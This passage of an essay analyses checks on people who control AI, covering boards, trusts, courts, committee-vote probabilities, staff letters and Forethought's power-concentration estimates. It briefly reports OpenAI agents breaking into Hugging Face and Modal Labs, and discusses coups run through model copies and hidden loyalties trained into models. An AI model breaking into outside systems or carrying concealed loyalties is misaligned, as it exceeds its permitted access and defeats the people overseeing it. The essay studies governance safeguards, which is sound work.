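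Madison allowed an exception for judges, because they need special skills and because permanent tenure soon stops them feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also liked that state and federal governments would control each other. OpenAI's restructuring is a small example, since the attorneys general who obtained commitments from the company were state officials, whom the president couldn't dismiss.

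Madison described two ways to protect people from an unjust majority. A society can create a power that doesn't depend on the majority, such as a hereditary king, or it can contain so many different interests that an unjust majority rarely forms. He thought the independent power "a precarious security", because it might side with the unjust majority or turn against everyone. An AI that governs because people believe it to be neutral would be an independent power of this kind. A group of trustees who elect one another is also one, on a much smaller scale.

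### Rules that insult honest people

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, objects that when the state writes its rules as if everyone were a cheat, some people who would have behaved well out of public spirit stop bothering. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, give two psychological reasons. People who feel controlled leave the responsibility to whoever controls them, and people whose good intentions go unrecognised lose some self-esteem, and with it the wish to do more than the rules require.

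Their main evidence comes from estimates of how much income people hid from tax in Switzerland's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, where citizens could propose laws and vote on them, the share of income hidden was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after allowing for tax rates, audits, fines and other differences. In the cantons that left the most to elected representatives, it was 4 points above the average. Neither the size of the fine nor the chance of an audit had a statistically reliable effect.

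A correlation across 26 cantons can't establish that voting rights made people honest, since cantons whose citizens were already honest may have given them more voting rights for that reason. The correlation also concerns ordinary taxpayers, who are very different from the founders of AI labs. Frey wants constitutions strict enough to deter exploitation, so he isn't recommending that people trust rulers. His remedy is the referendum, which lets voters overrule politicians as firmly as a court can.

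Frey's objection matters more for recruitment. In the worked example of three filters, 8 strongly ambitious people got through for every 9 others. Suppose a lab then adopts a rule that makes its leader easy to dismiss. If the rule puts off half of the ambitious candidates and nobody else, their share falls from 47% to 31%. If it instead puts off none of the ambitious but a third of the others, because they resent being under suspicion, the ambitious share rises to 57%. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI labs. But easy dismissal ought to deter someone who wants to be in charge more than someone who wants the job done, and Sutskever and Brockman offered to accept it in 2017. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which threatened the equity of departing staff who wouldn't promise silence, look much more like the rules Frey has in mind.

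### Nine checks compared

The cases include nine checks on people with power over AI. Some were formal bodies, and others were people in a position to object.

| Check | Who appointed it | What it could see | What it could stop | Whether anyone used it, and the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's co-founders, 2017 | Nobody; they were partners in the deal | The whole negotiation | Musk's terms, by refusing to sign | Yes; Musk left without control |
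| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Earlier directors | Staff memos and what Altman told it | Altman's employment | Yes; he returned within five days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's | Mostly what the company reports | Any release | It formally requested two delays; no known permanent halt |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Google and DeepMind, by agreement | Not public | Reportedly, Google's control of any AGI | No known use; Google later refused DeepMind independence |
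| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's board at first, then the trustees | Advance notice of some decisions | Amodei's employment, through four directors | It elected directors; no known use against management |
| Users and reporters watching Grok | Nobody | Public answers and some of the model's reasoning | Nothing | They exposed odd answers; xAI changed some instructions |
| US federal courts | Presidents and the Senate, for life | Emails and memos from the Anthropic lawsuits | Unlawful government orders | One court blocked most measures; another upheld a designation |
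| China's Standing Committee | Xi and other party leaders | Not public | In principle, any policy | No public record of it overruling Xi on AI |
| Albania's special prosecutors | A prosecutors' council | Witnesses, homes and bank records | Suspects' access to money and freedom of movement | Yes; charges, but no verdict yet |

Courts and prosecutors did comparatively well, and the officials they dealt with couldn't dismiss them. But OpenAI's independent directors didn't depend on Altman either, and they had an undisputed legal right to remove him. They lost because the people the company couldn't run without took his side. Musk failed in 2017 for much the same reason. He needed Sutskever and Brockman, and they wouldn't sign. DeepMind's founders had already sold their company, so they had little left to withhold from Google.

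Hume thought the House of Commons of his day could have taken every other power in the state, because it alone granted money. He argued that it held back because the king had so many offices to give out that most members would have lost by seizing more power. In a frontier lab, the chief executive has jobs and shares to offer, so the same kind of private interest protects the person the board is supposed to restrain.

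Information mattered as well. The government had to give judges its reasons and months of emails, while OpenAI's safety committee learns most of what it knows from the managers it oversees. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies have to disclose so little. Grok's users had no formal power, but they could see its answers, and xAI changed some of Grok's instructions out of embarrassment alone.

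Musk's deal needed his partners' signatures, so they could stop it by doing nothing. Under OpenAI's published rules, however, a release goes ahead unless the committee or the board objects.

A check therefore seems most likely to hold when the leader can't dismiss the people who operate it, they don't rely on him for information, nothing happens until they agree, and they control something he needs. Only the 2017 refusal clearly met all four conditions. Nine cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since several of these checks have never faced a leader determined to get past them.

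### A committee of five

Suppose five selectors must agree on what an AI ruler aims at, and each has a 47% chance of being strongly ambitious for control, the figure from the three-filter example. If each seat is an independent draw, the chance that exactly k of the five are ambitious is

C(5, k) × 0.47^k × 0.53^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. Adding the results for three, four and five gives a 44% chance of an ambitious majority. The chance that all five are ambitious is 0.47^5, or about 2%.

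Majority vote therefore hardly helps, because a single selector would be ambitious 47% of the time anyway. Committees work well when ambitious people are rare. In the original pool, where 10% are strongly ambitious, the chance of an ambitious majority is below 1%. But if four filters had raised the share to 64%, a committee would have a 75% chance of an ambitious majority, which is worse than the 64% chance that a single selector would be ambitious.

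If each of the five members has a veto, an AI that serves its selectors gets through only if all five are ambitious. But ambitious members can also use their vetoes to block any AI that counts everyone equally. If they do, and the other members block any AI that serves its selectors, a committee with both kinds of members can approve neither kind of AI.

| Votes needed | Self-serving AI ruler | AI ruler that counts everyone equally | Deadlock |
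| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| 5 of 5 | 2% | 4% | 94% |

When the committee fails to decide, as it does 94% of the time, people go on governing themselves. Deadlock becomes dangerous if somebody outside the committee is about to put their own AI in power. Members can also use a veto to extract favours. Madison had similar doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature. He thought it might not be used firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might be "perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones.

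Both voting rules depend on the members being independent. If one leader picks all five and always chooses people like himself, the whole committee is ambitious whenever he is, which is 47% of the time, and the voting rule makes no difference. If leaders do this half the time and otherwise leave the choice to chance, a self-serving AI wins unanimous approval 25% of the time instead of 2%. If the leader fills only four seats with people like himself, and the fifth goes to an outsider from the original pool who has a veto, the chance that all five are ambitious falls to 47% × 10%, or about 5%.

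The calculation leaves out rivalry among ambitious people. Each may want control for themselves, so three of them won't necessarily agree on the same AI, and Madison would have counted on that disagreement. It also leaves out that people with no ambition for control don't always object to others who have it. If each unambitious person objects to a self-serving AI only half the time, its chance of passing a unanimous vote rises from 2% to 21%. Sutskever and Brockman nearly kept quiet in 2017 because they expected the deal to make them rich.

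### Leaders who need fewer people

Refusing to cooperate was the most effective check in these cases, and AI could make it much less effective. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content than one that taxes their wages.

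In 2023, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, and the other 25 could not have run the company. But in June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If AI did most of the research too, 25 people might be able to run such a company.

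Less power for staff wouldn't always help the chief executive. OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to defeat a board that had dismissed the chief executive. The board of a highly automated lab would have less to fear from a walkout, but it would still have to get control of the computers from the person it had just dismissed. Automation moves power from employees to whoever holds the passwords, who is more likely to be a manager than a part-time director.

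Heads of government may gain in a similar way. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. No president can personally supervise about two million civil servants, but an AI that read their work and reported disobedience could do it for the president.

Speed is another problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade while people went on thinking and meeting at their usual pace. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Judge Lin took a month to block the measures against Anthropic and six months to reach a judgment. At ten times the current rate of progress, ten months' worth of new technology would have arrived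 before the first ruling and five years' worth before the second.

Checks on releases also miss whatever a company keeps for itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect labs to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to hold some back to stay ahead of competitors. According to the OpenAI statement that Nolan quotes, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype the company never intended to release. A committee that reviewed only proposed releases would never have considered it. Stix and colleagues want labs to set up a separate board for internal use, restrict which staff can use the strongest models, and tell selected government agencies about a system before using it.

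AI could also help the people doing the checking. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought favours ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems. A congressional committee with a few dozen staff could then examine far more of a department's records than it can now. But if Congress and the executive branch bought their AI from the same company, both would have to trust that company.

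### Letters from the staff

AI company employees used some of their remaining influence in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still took the Pentagon's work.

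The larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatures from people at the leading labs, including Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Soon afterwards, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and listed Sutskever among them. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. OpenAI backed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

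The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each player gains by defecting. Altman said the break-in had made OpenAI pause its own training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

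The letter is a weak check on lab heads. Amodei signed it, so it can hardly restrain him, and the signatories didn't threaten any action if they were ignored. OpenAI's staff did make a threat in 2023, and it worked. But the letter shows that employees of competing companies can agree on something important. If they jointly refused to build a particular system, a government that met resistance at one lab couldn't turn to another, as the Pentagon did in February, but this would work only while the labs still need them.

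The signatories also rely on the government to use any new tools well, but so far it has mostly left oversight to the companies. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

### An AI that refuses

If AI replaces the employees and soldiers who could once refuse an order, perhaps the AI could refuse instead. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its model constitution, even when the order comes from Anthropic. Such a check would have two of the advantages that OpenAI's safety committee lacks. The plotters would be using the model to carry out their plan, so it would have information about much of what they were doing, and they couldn't go ahead without its cooperation.

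However, the "many hands" that Anthropic wants Claude to join were a protection because they belonged to different people. Someone planning a coup with 100,000 soldiers has to worry that any of them might refuse or talk, but a coup using 100,000 copies of one model would depend on a single set of weights. In the committee calculation, those copies would count as one member, chosen by the company that trained them. Using models from several developers would restore some independence, although labs copy each other's methods.

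Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, and outsiders don't know who within the company has the final say. A leader who controlled its official processes could use them to retrain Claude, and Anthropic asks Claude in the constitution not to undermine such retraining. Claude's refusal therefore protects people mainly against thieves, rogue employees and sudden changes of mind at the top, and much less against a patient chief executive with the board's support.

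In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes taking this decision away from companies. They would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and have internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training in a different loyalty. They would also have to sell outsiders any model they used themselves. A third party would verify that they met both requirements.

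Cotra's proposal would clearly help in a country with fair elections and independent courts, but it would do little good where the ruler writes the law. Even in the United States, the law hadn't caught up with AI surveillance, which is partly why Amodei refused the Pentagon. Verification is also difficult because nobody can yet fully inspect a large model for hidden loyalties.

### Forethought's estimates

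*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall risk at about 14%, plus whatever risk they saw in cases where at least one fails.

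Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. Nonplus rates these as less likely mainly because a government would probably notice a company on its own territory gaining too much power, and could intervene.

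The US government showed that it can restrain an AI company when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Whether it would see the danger in time is more doubtful. Cotra points out that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability, and the leading company might not release its best system. If Stix and colleagues are right about how little outsiders know of companies' internal systems, the 8% figure may be too low.

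A partnership between a head of government and a company would be the hardest case for Madison's plan, which depends on the two opposing each other. Anthropic and the Pentagon opposed each other in February, but OpenAI was ready to take over the contract. Such a partnership would also unite the two parties that would have to choose an AI ruler, the one that controls the system and the one that controls the office.

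Nonplus describes these figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges for them. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total. If that ranking is roughly right, how a country picks its president or party leader matters more than how a lab picks its chief executive. The outcome nonplus describes also includes cases without an AI ruler, since two dozen people could run the world with AI advisers and never give a machine formal authority over anyone.

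### Letting other people choose

Another way to deal with adverse selection is to choose the selectors by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly, where ordinary people hear from experts and then vote. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens and a judge as chair before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Ambition doesn't improve a person's chance of being drawn, so if 10% of the pool is strongly ambitious for control, an assembly of 100 has practically no chance of an ambitious majority.

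Choosing members by lottery doesn't remove all self-selection, because many people decline the invitation. Members also depend heavily on whoever chooses the experts, and very few of them could tell whether a model had been trained as its developer described. If having power changes people, as Hibbard feared, members would also need short terms. But their main weakness is that they control nothing a lab or a president needs. The Irish assembly could only make recommendations, which parliament and the voters were free to reject.

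An assembly would be more useful for vetoing an AI ruler from outside than for designing one. Auditors the developer didn't choose could help it answer narrow questions, such as whether a proposed system counts everyone equally and who could change it. But the veto would work only if a legislature banned deploying the system without the assembly's consent and courts enforced the ban.

Frey would probably prefer a referendum, which gives everyone a say and is harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few strangers. But leaders often choose the question and the timing. In 1802 Napoleon asked French voters whether he should be consul for life, and the official count gave him more than 99% of the vote. A ruler who controlled an unusually persuasive AI would have an even greater advantage.

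People in other countries, whom a powerful AI ruler might also affect, have no vote in a national assembly or referendum, but an international body could give them one. Nolan reports that some experts favour an agreement on AI similar to nuclear arms control, with limits on every country and ways to verify them. However, governments would appoint the international body's members, so the heads of government who account for most of nonplus's 23% would choose the people who select the ruler.

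Their rivalry might still make the body useful. American and Chinese appointees would be unlikely to approve an AI that served only one of their leaders, so giving each side a veto would block the most obviously self-serving choices. It would also block many other proposals, as vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council often have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. Until then, neither government can be sure of winning, so each has a reason to accept a veto that it would refuse once it was ahead.
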